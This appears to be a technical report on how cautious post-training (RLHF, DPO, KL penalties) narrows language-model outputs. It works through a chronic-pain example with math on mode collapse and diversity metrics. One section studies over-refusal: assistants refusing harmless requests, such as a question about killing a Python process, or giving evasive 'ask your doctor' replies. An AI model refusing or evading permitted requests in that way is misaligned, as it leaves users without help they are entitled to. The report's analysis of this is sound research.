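# Risk-averse training of language models and the narrowing of their outputs

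## How caution is trained into language models, and what narrowing means

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until an end marker comes up. Companies that turn such models into assistants train them further, partly to make harmful, false or embarrassing answers rare. Users have noticed that the resulting assistants also tend to repeat themselves, refuse harmless requests and sound alike. Caution may cause some of this, because training against bad outputs may also remove acceptable ones. Narrowing is this unintended loss of acceptable outputs. It is hard to tell whether caution causes it, because the same training also teaches a model format, tone and reasoning.

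### A model as a spread of answers

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, pictures this as a tree in which every possible text is a path, including helpful replies, refusals and gibberish. Training moves probability between paths. Because the probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of one answer lowers the combined probability of the others. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities when the software draws a token, but doesn't change the model.

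This report's running example is a prompt from *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026): "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" A model might put 20% of its probability on answers that lead with physiotherapy, 15% on non-opioid drugs, 10% on a careful account of long-term opioid use, which doctors disagree about, and 0.1% on answers that contain a dangerous dose.

### From text predictor to assistant

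Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Post-training is all the later training that turns it into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

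Training a model to be cautious usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the data now consist of prompts paired with good answers, which it learns to imitate.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score well, rather than to imitate examples. People compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. The reward model only approximates what people want, and an algorithm that optimizes too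 strongly for its scores finds high-scoring answers that read badly. Developers therefore commonly add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output distribution moves away from that of the reference model, the model from which training started.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains a model on the preferred and rejected answers themselves, with a simple loss function and without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. It relies on a formula, set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), for the best possible model under a KL penalty. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check, such as a test that a piece of code must pass, replaces the reward model.

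Fine-tuning only gives a model answers to copy, while RLHF and DPO, as Lambert stresses, also give it answers to avoid. This difference matters a good deal for the study of caution.

### Four ways to train caution

The simplest way for developers to train caution into a language model is to add cautious answers to its fine-tuning data, such as refusals, warnings, or suggestions to see a doctor. These examples don't mark which part of the prompt made it risky, so the model can also learn to refuse in response to harmless phrases that appeared in risky prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines this mechanism.

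A penalty changes the score instead. The developer subtracts points from harmful or false answers or, in DPO, marks them as the rejected answer in a pair. With this kind of penalty, enough extra helpfulness can outweigh a little more harm.

A limit on expected harm prevents that trade. The developer scores helpfulness and harm separately, and looks for the most helpful model whose average harm stays under a fixed level. Once harm is under that level, training doesn't reward reducing it further.

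Ordinary training maximises the average reward over all answers, while training with a worst-case objective maximises the average over only the worst fraction of them, a quantity called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

Suppose, as an invented example, that one answer in a thousand to the question about pain recommends a lethal dose and scores −100, while every other answer scores zero. The lethal answers lower the plain average by 0.1 points, which a slightly warmer tone in other answers could offset. A penalty that counts harm ten times over raises that loss to 1 point. A limit of 0.05 points on the average harm per answer forces the lethal answers down to one in two thousand and then has no further effect. If only the worst 1% of answers are averaged, the lethal ones make up a tenth of them and lower the average by 10 points, a hundred times as much as in the plain average.

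Penalties, limits and worst-case objectives are all forms of risk-averse optimisation, which gives bad outcomes more weight than an average would. Training on cautious examples involves no such weighting, though the finished model may behave much the same. Caution can also arise without anyone designing it. If the people who compare answers tend to prefer the careful one, the reward model will score carefulness highly even without a separate penalty. Partly for this reason, most studies of lost variety cannot isolate the effect of caution, because they compare a base model with a finished assistant.

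### Three kinds of narrowing

Narrowing concerns only the parts of an answer that ought to vary. Dhingra argues that answers to the question about pain should offer a diverse range of treatments, but should agree on the facts about drug interactions and consistently avoid dangerous doses.

Narrowing can show up when someone asks one model the same question about pain treatment many times. Before post-training, ten answers might variously lead with physiotherapy, nerve blocks, talking therapy or opioids. Afterwards, all ten might recommend gentle exercise, an over-the-counter painkiller and a visit to the doctor. This is a fall in output diversity, the degree to which answers to the same prompt differ. Researchers usually call it mode collapse when nearly all the probability is on one or a few answers, though Rios-Sialer notes that they use the term loosely. A patient who asks once will not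 notice the change. The undated essay *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that the problem persists partly because the default answer looks better than before and the loss is visible only across many outputs. The loss is not always large. Dhingra distinguishes variety between answers from variety within a single answer, and an assistant that lists the same eight treatments every time still offers plenty of variety within each answer.

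Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that the model could have answered without harm. For example, a patient asks a medical question and is told only that the assistant cannot give medical advice. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates the problem with "How to kill a python process", a programming question that contains alarming words. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) treats over-refusal as a possible side effect of stronger safety training. A common test, XSTest, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts, and it measures over-refusal by the refusal rate on the safe prompts. That rate misses evasive replies such as "ask your doctor", which can pass as answers. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) points out that a response that does not refuse has not necessarily complied. Refusals also tend to use stock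 phrases, so a model that over-refuses will often look less varied, and a study that only counts different answers will not separate over-refusal from narrowing.

Similarity across models and users can't be detected by studying a single model. Ten assistants from ten companies could each give varied answers and still draw on the same six treatments, so a patient who asked a second assistant would not get an independent opinion. Each model can also give much the same answer every time while differing from the others. Dhingra collects evidence of convergence both between independently trained models and among people who write or brainstorm with their help. In medicine, convergence is dangerous because an error in the common advice would reach everyone who receives it.

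### Why a fall in total variety proves little

Suppose a base model gives ten different answers to the question about pain, each with a probability of 10%, and four of them are dangerous. Ideal safety training removes those four and leaves the other six equally likely, which narrows the list without losing anything of value. Now suppose the training also puts 90% of the probability on one of the six and leaves 2% for each of the others. The model still no longer gives the dangerous answers, but five good ones have become rare.

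Entropy puts numbers on this. It is −Σ p log p, summed over the possible answers with their probabilities p. It is zero when one answer is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, which here runs from 10 for the base model to 6 after ideal training and 1.6 after the lopsided kind. Entropy also splits exactly into parts. If b is the probability of a bad answer, then

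H(all) = H(b, 1−b) + b·H(bad) + (1−b)·H(acceptable).

The first term is the uncertainty about whether an answer will be bad. Successful training reduces b to zero, which eliminates the first two terms. Narrowing refers only to a fall in H(acceptable).

Successfully removing bad outputs always shortens the list of possible answers, but it can increase entropy, which also takes account of each answer's probability. If a model gives one bad answer 90% of the time and two good ones 5% of the time each, its effective number of answers, calculated from entropy, is about 1.5. Removing the bad answer raises that number to 2. This can happen when a model usually repeats a popular misconception.

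Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, apply the same reasoning to real models. They draw 16 answers per prompt on mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks, measure how much the answers differ, and then repeat the measurement on only the correct ones. Any loss of diversity that remains among the correct answers counts as genuine narrowing. The method needs an automatic check of correctness, which doesn't exist for the question about pain. Someone has to judge which treatments are acceptable, and where doctors disagree, the result depends largely on that judgment.

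### What the measures miss

Entropy has three weaknesses. It treats any two different answers as wholly different, so ten paraphrases of "see a physiotherapist" count as ten answers. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) points out this limitation in the family of counts built on entropy. Entropy also ignores quality, so random words score very highly. Finally, researchers can't compute it exactly over all the answers a model could give, because there are far too many, so they estimate it from samples or measure it token by token.

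Distinct n-grams are easier to compute. The score is the share of all runs of n consecutive words in a set of answers that are unique, so it captures differences in wording but largely misses differences in meaning. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt that differed as much as possible, and then to rephrase one of them five times. Across three tasks, the best cut-off on the distinct n-gram score told the varied sets from the rephrased ones 67% to 77% of the time, compared with 81% to 95% for human ratings and 50% for guessing. The score can even rise when answers become more alike in meaning. On story-writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues compared the base version of Olmo 3, an open model family, with a version trained to reason step by step. A length-adjusted count of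 distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 in the base version to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while a measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

That measure of meaning was embedding distance. A separate network turns each answer into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the score is the average distance between all pairs. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of text whose variety they controlled. They found that average pairwise distance often ranked the collections wrongly and that its weaknesses varied with the embedding model, and they advise against using it. Their texts were Wikipedia sentences rather than answers to one prompt, so the finding does not overturn the many studies that rely on the measure, but small differences in the score are weak evidence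 of a difference in variety. The score also rises more slowly as variety increases. For equally common and wholly unrelated answers, it is 0.5 with two distinct answers, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight.

An effective number avoids the flattening, since it doubles when the number of unrelated answers doubles. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) extends the entropy-based count so that near-duplicates count as nearly one answer. The score starts from a table of similarities between all pairs of answers, divides the table by the number of answers, and takes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. The user has to choose the similarity function, and Friedman and Dieng recommend measuring quality separately. A Vendi Score is also not an independent check on an average distance computed from the same embeddings.

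In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) use a measure closer to what a user would care about. They count two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100.

Pass@k, which is used for tasks with checkable answers, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Researchers estimate it from n attempts, c of them correct, as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting a range of k, because the scores for one attempt and for many can move in opposite directions. For example, if a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time before training, and afterward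 solves one 90% of the time and the other never, pass@1 rises from 10% to 45% while pass@64 falls from almost 100% to 50%. A very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck, which is why *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32. Pass@k also ignores variety among correct solutions, as *LUMOS* (2026) notes, so a model that gives the same correct proof every time scores 100% at every k.

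## Theory: what the training objective asks for

Narrowing could come from the training objective or from the way an algorithm optimizes it. If even a model that optimized the objective perfectly would have narrow outputs, the objective is the cause, and a better algorithm or longer training won't fix the problem.

### The best possible model under a KL penalty

RLHF and DPO both aim for the model that maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty. For a single prompt, that quantity is

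J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)],

summed over all possible answers y. Here π(y) is the probability of answer y under the trained model, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and R(y) is its reward. The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. If β is zero, the best model gives only the highest-scoring answer. For this reason *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls plain reward maximisation a flawed objective for fine-tuning language models.

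The optimum takes only a few steps to find. Since R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))].

The products π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) don't sum to one, so divide each by their total, Z, and call the resulting distribution π*. Then

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is

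π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

Ideal training multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Adding the same number to every reward changes nothing, because the rescaling cancels it. Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward. Limiting average harm leads to the same formula, with a harm penalty just large enough to meet the limit. The formula doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning on cautious examples, because that method has no reward.

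### A worked example

Take the question about chronic pain and sort the possible answers into four kinds. A leads with physiotherapy, B leads with non-opioid drugs, C gives a careful account of long-term opioid use, and H contains a dangerous dose. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. (A real model would give H far less, but a large figure keeps the arithmetic visible.)

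Let β be 0.1, and suppose that training penalises only H, by 1 point. The factor for A, B and C is exp(0) = 1, and the factor for H is exp(−10) ≈ 0.00005. After rescaling, A has a probability of 0.44, B 0.33 and C 0.22, while H's probability is almost zero. The ratios among A, B and C stay at 4:3:2 whatever the size of the penalty, so at the optimum a penalty that falls only on harmful answers causes no narrowing.

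Suppose the scorer is more cautious and also deducts 0.2 points from B, because drugs have side effects, and 0.5 points from C, because opioids are addictive. The factor is exp(−2), or 0.135, for B and exp(−5), or 0.007, for C. The probability of A rises to 0.91, while B falls to 0.09 and C to 0.003. H was already negligible, so the extra caution adds almost no safety. The outputs narrow because the scorer ranks the acceptable answers against each other, and a small β turns small differences in score into a near-exclusive choice of A.

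| Training | A | B | C | H | Effective number of acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.9 |
| H charged 1; β = 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | under 0.001 | 2.9 |
| B charged 0.2, C 0.5, H 1; β = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | under 0.001 | 1.4 |
| B charged 0.2, C 0.5, H 1; β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.7 |
| B charged 0.2, C 0.5, H 10; β = 1 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.16 | under 0.001 | 2.7 |

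Raising β to 1 preserves most of the variety but leaves H at 5%. Also raising the penalty on H to 10 removes the harm and keeps the variety. The result depends on how large the gap between harmful and acceptable answers is relative to the gaps among acceptable answers.

This also explains how a heavier weight on harm can narrow a model. Suppose a harm classifier gives H a score of 1, B a score of 0.02 and C a score of 0.05. With β at 0.1 and a harm weight of 1, the result is the last row of the table. If the developer raises the weight to 10, the penalties on B and C become 0.2 and 0.5, and the probability of A rises from 0.52 to 0.91, even though the probability of H was already only about six in a million.

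A, B, C and H are kinds of answer, each covering a vast number of texts. The formula applies directly to kinds if all texts of a kind get the same reward. Otherwise the factor for a kind is the average of exp(R/β) over its texts, and at a small β the few highest-scoring texts dominate that average. A scorer that gives A and C the same average reward can therefore still favour the one with more unusually high-scoring texts.

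### Small gaps and inherited imbalances

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this optimum to explain why reinforcement learning so often reduces variety. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and leaves

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp[(R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β].

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 whatever the value of β, and the ratio stays the same as in the reference model. Equal rewards are usual in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer receives 1 and every wrong one 0. In one simulation, one of two equally good answers was 15 times as probable as the other both before and after training.

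GX-Chen and colleagues count such a case as collapse, because they call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. By that standard, a model can fail without having lost anything, because the rare answer was already rare before training. The result is reassuring about what caution removes, since training with a scorer that gives all acceptable answers the same reward preserves their relative probabilities in the reference model.

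When two answers have different rewards, a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues take a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, and a reward gap of 0.1. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the better-scoring one ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely. At the same β, a gap of 0.0023 is enough to make it ten times as likely. A reward model can hardly be that accurate, so much of the resulting preference may reflect noise in the scores.

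A rarer answer becomes as likely as a more common one only if its reward is higher by exactly the right amount. In another simulation, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference model gave the lower-scoring one almost seven times as often. By the formula, training makes the two equally likely when β is about 0.132. The trained model gave the lower-scoring answer more often at a β of 0.15, and the higher-scoring one more often at 0.10. In the pain example, with β at 0.1, C would need a reward 0.07 points above A's to become as likely as A. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy gives rare good answers a bonus of this kind.

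### Why the other direction of KL need not help

The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's own answers. Forward KL averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's answers. It grows without limit as the trained model's probability of giving one of those answers approaches zero, so people often expect it to preserve variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this version too. It is

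π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratios, and a small β again concentrates probability on the top scorer. The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that, in common settings, both kinds of penalty tend to favour a single high-reward region, whichever algorithm does the optimising.

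Forward KL softens the effect somewhat. With the cautious scorer and β at 0.1, A has a probability of 0.83 instead of 0.91, and C has 0.036 instead of 0.003. But H also keeps a probability of nearly 1%, about 900 times its probability under reverse KL. Making H as rare as it is under reverse KL would take a penalty of roughly 1,000 points instead of 1. Forward KL preserves rare answers whether or not they are acceptable, so it is awkward for a developer who wants to make certain answers rare.

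Some training code may use forward KL by accident. GX-Chen and colleagues cite GRPO as a likely case. GRPO is a popular algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards.

### How a narrow majority becomes a near-certainty

The rewards in RLHF come from people who disagree. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, ask whether a trained model would reflect this disagreement. Developers usually fit the reward model so that the share of people who prefer y₁ to y₂ is exp(R(y₁)) / [exp(R(y₁)) + exp(R(y₂))]. If 51% of raters prefer an answer that avoids opioids and 49% prefer one that discusses them, the two rewards differ by only 0.04.

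Without a KL penalty, the best model always gives the majority's answer. With a KL penalty and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the result depends on β. At a β of 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' 51 to 49 split. The split becomes 60 to 40 at 0.1 and 98 to 2 at 0.01. A slight majority for the safer answer, combined with a small β, could therefore make a model cautious without any rater insisting on caution.

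The reference model adds its own bias because its probabilities multiply the raters' preferences. If it almost never gives one of two answers, the trained model will almost never give that answer either, even if many raters like it. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case "preference collapse" and show that replacing KL with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias.

To find out whether the extreme case arises in practice, they sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the reference model assigned one response a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length are responsible, because each additional token lowers the probability of a text. If so, the finding is weaker than it looks, because an extreme ratio between two texts does not mean that either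 kind of answer is rare. A model may write long answers half the time, and any particular long answer would still be improbable, mainly because there are so many possible ones.

Developers cannot simply drop the reference model either. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which in theory makes the model match the raters' split exactly. OPT-1.3B stopped writing natural sentences. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it was choosing between at each step, was over 2,300, compared with 7 under the KL penalty. Most possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model may score them inaccurately. A modified version, which kept the KL penalty for texts to which the reference model assigns low probability, wrote normally. It matched the reward model's preferences better than standard RLHF did, but its outputs had lower entropy, so a model can match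 its raters' preferences more closely and still produce less varied text.

### Maximising an average

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the practice of maximising an average reward. An outcome counts towards the average in proportion to its probability, so training reinforces common outcomes more than rare ones of the same quality. Their model of this has one adjustable number for each outcome and climbs the average reward in tiny steps. The balance between outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

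d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where a, the advantage, is an outcome's reward minus the current average. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the likelier one pulls ahead. Its lead then increases the size of its next update.

In the pain example, this equation gives a narrower distribution than the KL optimum did. Suppose again that only H loses a point, but there is no KL penalty. As long as H keeps the average reward below zero, A, B and C all have the same positive advantage, and A's probability grows relative to the other two. When H has fallen from 10% to 0.1%, solving the equation numerically puts A at about 68% and C at about 10%, compared with 44% and 22% at the KL optimum.

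Yet the objective doesn't require this narrowing. Once H is gone, every mixture of A, B and C has the same average reward, so the narrowing comes from how training proceeds. Sinha and colleagues call collapse an inevitable consequence of the objective, whatever the algorithm or regularisation, but their proof doesn't establish this because it contains no KL or entropy term. Adding a KL penalty creates a different optimum, at which equally rewarded answers keep the ratios they had in the reference model. There is also no collapse when all outcomes earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero and the policy doesn't change.

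One of their experiments suggests that the problem extends beyond the cases the proof covers. In a small grid world, 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another, and both goals gave the same reward. A model trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus found both goals early on, but ended up going to the one with more paths nearly every time. A kind of answer that a language model can phrase in many ways might have a similar advantage.

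### Non-zero probability and variety

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) read the KL optimum as a guarantee against collapse. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, they train one model to write faulty reasoning steps and another to catch them. They derive the same optimum in an appendix and point out that an exponential is never zero, so every answer with some probability under the reference model keeps some after training. They conclude that the model that writes faulty steps "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

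The premise is correct, but a non-zero probability guarantees very little variety. Under the cautious scorer, C keeps a probability of 0.003, so a patient would see it about once in 330 answers. With β at 0.01, its probability falls to about one in 10²², which is still not zero. H, the dangerous answer, also keeps a non-zero probability, but developers would not take that as evidence that the model still gives dangerous advice. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the model concentrates on the highest-reward answers as β approaches zero.

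They also use an entropy bonus, which has a larger effect because it flattens the reference probabilities and weakens the rewards. In the pain example, a bonus with the same weight as the KL penalty raises C from 0.3% to 4% and H from about one in 100,000 to one in 400.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a related argument about the size of the penalty. The paper concerns models that learn to reason without an answer key, earning a reward when an answer matches the one most of their attempts reach. Such a model might earn the reward without getting better at the task, by making all its reasoning alike. According to one of the paper's lemmas, the KL penalty for this collapse would grow at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. The proof assumes that the collapse shifts the model's token probabilities at a fixed fraction of positions, as reciting one text word for word would.

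A KL penalty strongly discourages a model from repeating one text, but it may do little to stop it from always giving the same advice. Suppose a model always leads with physiotherapy but otherwise writes exactly as the reference model does when it gives that kind of answer. Its KL divergence from the reference model is −log 0.4, about 0.92, regardless of the answers' length. With β at 0.1, the penalty for losing B and C completely is 0.09 points, less than half of what the cautious scorer deducts for a single answer of kind B.

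### From the optimum to real training

These results rest on idealized assumptions. Xiao and colleagues explicitly assume that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best one. Juneja and colleagues caution that even if an equilibrium between their two models exists in theory, there may be no set of network weights that achieves it, and training is not guaranteed to find it. The derivations also hold the reward fixed, whereas developers may retrain a reward model or change their scoring rules during training. Real training often stops early, which leaves the model somewhere between its starting point and the optimum.

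Two experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues show that trained models can miss the optimum in either direction. In the first, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. The optimum keeps the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s. However, across a range of penalty strengths (β), all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving only one number. Most runs settled on 1, which the reference model had favoured. A run that settles on 2 reverses the reference model's preference, which no value of β can explain when the rewards are equal.

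The second experiment used open-ended prompts, a learned reward model and Qwen3-1.7B. Before training, the model gave an average of 4.01 distinct answers per prompt. After training with each of two standard algorithms, it gave 3.96 and 3.88, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.22 to 0.19. Any loss of variety was small, far below the factors of 10⁴³ that the formula allows.

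The most important assumption for caution is that each answer's probability can change independently. In a real network, all answers depend on the same weights, so a training step that lowers the probability of H will also shift those of A, B and C. A penalty on H alone does no damage at the optimum, but it may do some before training reaches it.

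## Theory: what a penalty does to the other answers

A penalty can damage other answers during training partly because of how a model computes its probabilities. At each position in a text, the network gives every possible next token a score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

A penalty on one token changes all the scores, and its effect on the other tokens depends largely on how likely the penalised token was beforehand.

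### One step of a penalty

Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a target token, and the usual penalty reverses that step to lower the log-probability of a penalised token y. The derivative of log p_y is 1 − p_y with respect to y's own score and −pᵢ with respect to the score of any other token i. A downward step of size η therefore lowers y's score by η(1 − p_y) and raises the score of every other token i by ηpᵢ, so the increase is largest for tokens that were already likely and almost zero for rare ones.

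Suppose a model has begun its answer to the question about chronic pain with "You could try". The next word is physiotherapy, ibuprofen, acupuncture or morphine, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. If training penalises morphine with η = 1, its score falls by 0.99, and the other three scores rise by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.09. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its score change gives 1.093, 0.405, 0.098 and 0.004. Dividing by their sum, 1.600, gives new probabilities of 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002.

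Ibuprofen and acupuncture have become less likely, although neither was penalised. Physiotherapy gained 8.3 percentage points. Only 0.8 of those points came from morphine, and the rest came from the other two acceptable answers. At the optimum under a KL penalty, all three acceptable answers would have kept their original ratios.

Suppose instead that exercise would aggravate this patient's injury, so training penalises physiotherapy. The score for physiotherapy falls by only 0.4, and the other scores rise by 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. The new probabilities are 0.44 for physiotherapy and 0.44, 0.11 and 0.01 for the alternatives. All three alternatives have become more likely and the distribution is flatter, but the gains are uneven. Ibuprofen was 3.3 times as likely as acupuncture before the step and is 4.1 times as likely after it.

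| | Physiotherapy | Ibuprofen | Acupuncture | Morphine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| One penalty on morphine | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Five penalties on morphine | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.004 | under 0.001 |
| One penalty on physiotherapy | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Three penalties on physiotherapy | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.085 | 0.007 |

After five penalties on morphine, the model recommends physiotherapy almost every time. Repeatedly penalizing physiotherapy also narrows the recommendations eventually. By the third penalty, physiotherapy is rare, the model mostly recommends ibuprofen, and acupuncture is less likely than it was at the start. So a penalty that spreads probability across answers while its target is common will concentrate it once the target is rare.

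For small steps, an unpenalised token gains probability only if its current probability is above Σpⱼ² − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the penalised token. The sum Σpⱼ² is the average probability of a token sampled from the model, which is 0.46 here. If the penalised token's probability is above 0.46, every other token gains. If the penalised token is very rare, only tokens with a probability above about 0.46 gain, and here the only such token is physiotherapy.

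The rule also suggests why the source of the penalised text matters. On-policy training uses outputs that the current model just produced, while off-policy training uses stored ones. If training penalised every token the model sampled, the changes to the scores would cancel out on average. They don't cancel in this way for stored text, because it can contain tokens that the model would almost never produce.

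### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this movement of probability towards the most likely output the squeezing effect. For a simple classifier with a softmax output, they prove that a penalty always lowers the probability of the penalised output and raises that of the most likely other output. Among the remaining outputs, likely ones tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked and when the penalised output is already unlikely.

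One example is a classifier with 50 classes. Penalising the most likely class moved its probability to three other fairly likely classes and left the rest almost unchanged. Penalising a class with a probability of about one in 100,000 sharply raised the probability of the most likely class and lowered that of every other class, including those three.

Ren (2025) gives an intuitive explanation in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. A softmax probability is a fraction, so a training step can shrink it by lowering the numerator or raising the denominator. The exponential function is steeper at higher values, so increasing the highest score raises the denominator fastest.

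DPO is an obvious place to look for squeezing, since it usually trains on stored pairs of answers. With y⁺ as the preferred answer and y⁻ as the rejected one, its loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that training can therefore minimise it by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero, whatever happens to the preferred one. For example, suppose the preferred answer falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the rejected one from 0.1 to 0.001. The loss improves, yet the two answers have given up 0.3 of probability between them, and the loss doesn't specify where it should go.

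Ren and Sutherland looked for that missing probability in small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 comparisons from each of two common datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, and random sentences. As DPO training continued, all of these became less likely. The probability moved to whichever token was already most likely at each position. The summed log-probability of those top tokens, measured along the preferred answer, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.

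The fall in the rephrasings matters most for narrowing, because a rephrased good answer is normally still good, while losing answers to other questions does no harm. But a rephrasing gives the same advice as the original, so this experiment shows only that the model lost acceptable wordings. It leaves open whether the model also lost acceptable answers that give different advice.

Two features of DPO might be expected to prevent squeezing. The first is that it raises the preferred answer while lowering the rejected one, but Ren notes that this helps only until the two answers diverge. When the preferred and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text, the boosts to all the other tokens cancel. Once one answer has begun "I think" and the other "I don't", each later token follows different text, and the squeezing can build up along the rest of the answer.

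DPO's push weakens only slowly as the gap between the answers grows. With β at 0.1, a rejected answer whose likelihood relative to the preferred one has fallen by a factor of almost two million still receives 38% of the initial push. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, finds that the push often weakens too little for "easy negatives", the rejected answers that a model already separates easily from good ones.

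Ren and Sutherland used the theory to devise a remedy. Before DPO, they fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that DPO would no longer penalise rare text. After four passes of DPO, this model's answers won 69% of comparisons against the standard model's with ChatGPT as the judge, and 60% with Claude. Using this remedy in safety training would require first teaching a model to give harmful answers.

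### Likelihood displacement

The preferred answer itself can become less likely during preference training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Some papers, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, use the term interchangeably with squeezing. But squeezing means that probability moves to the most likely output, while displaced probability can move to other outputs, including answers that mean the opposite of the preferred one.

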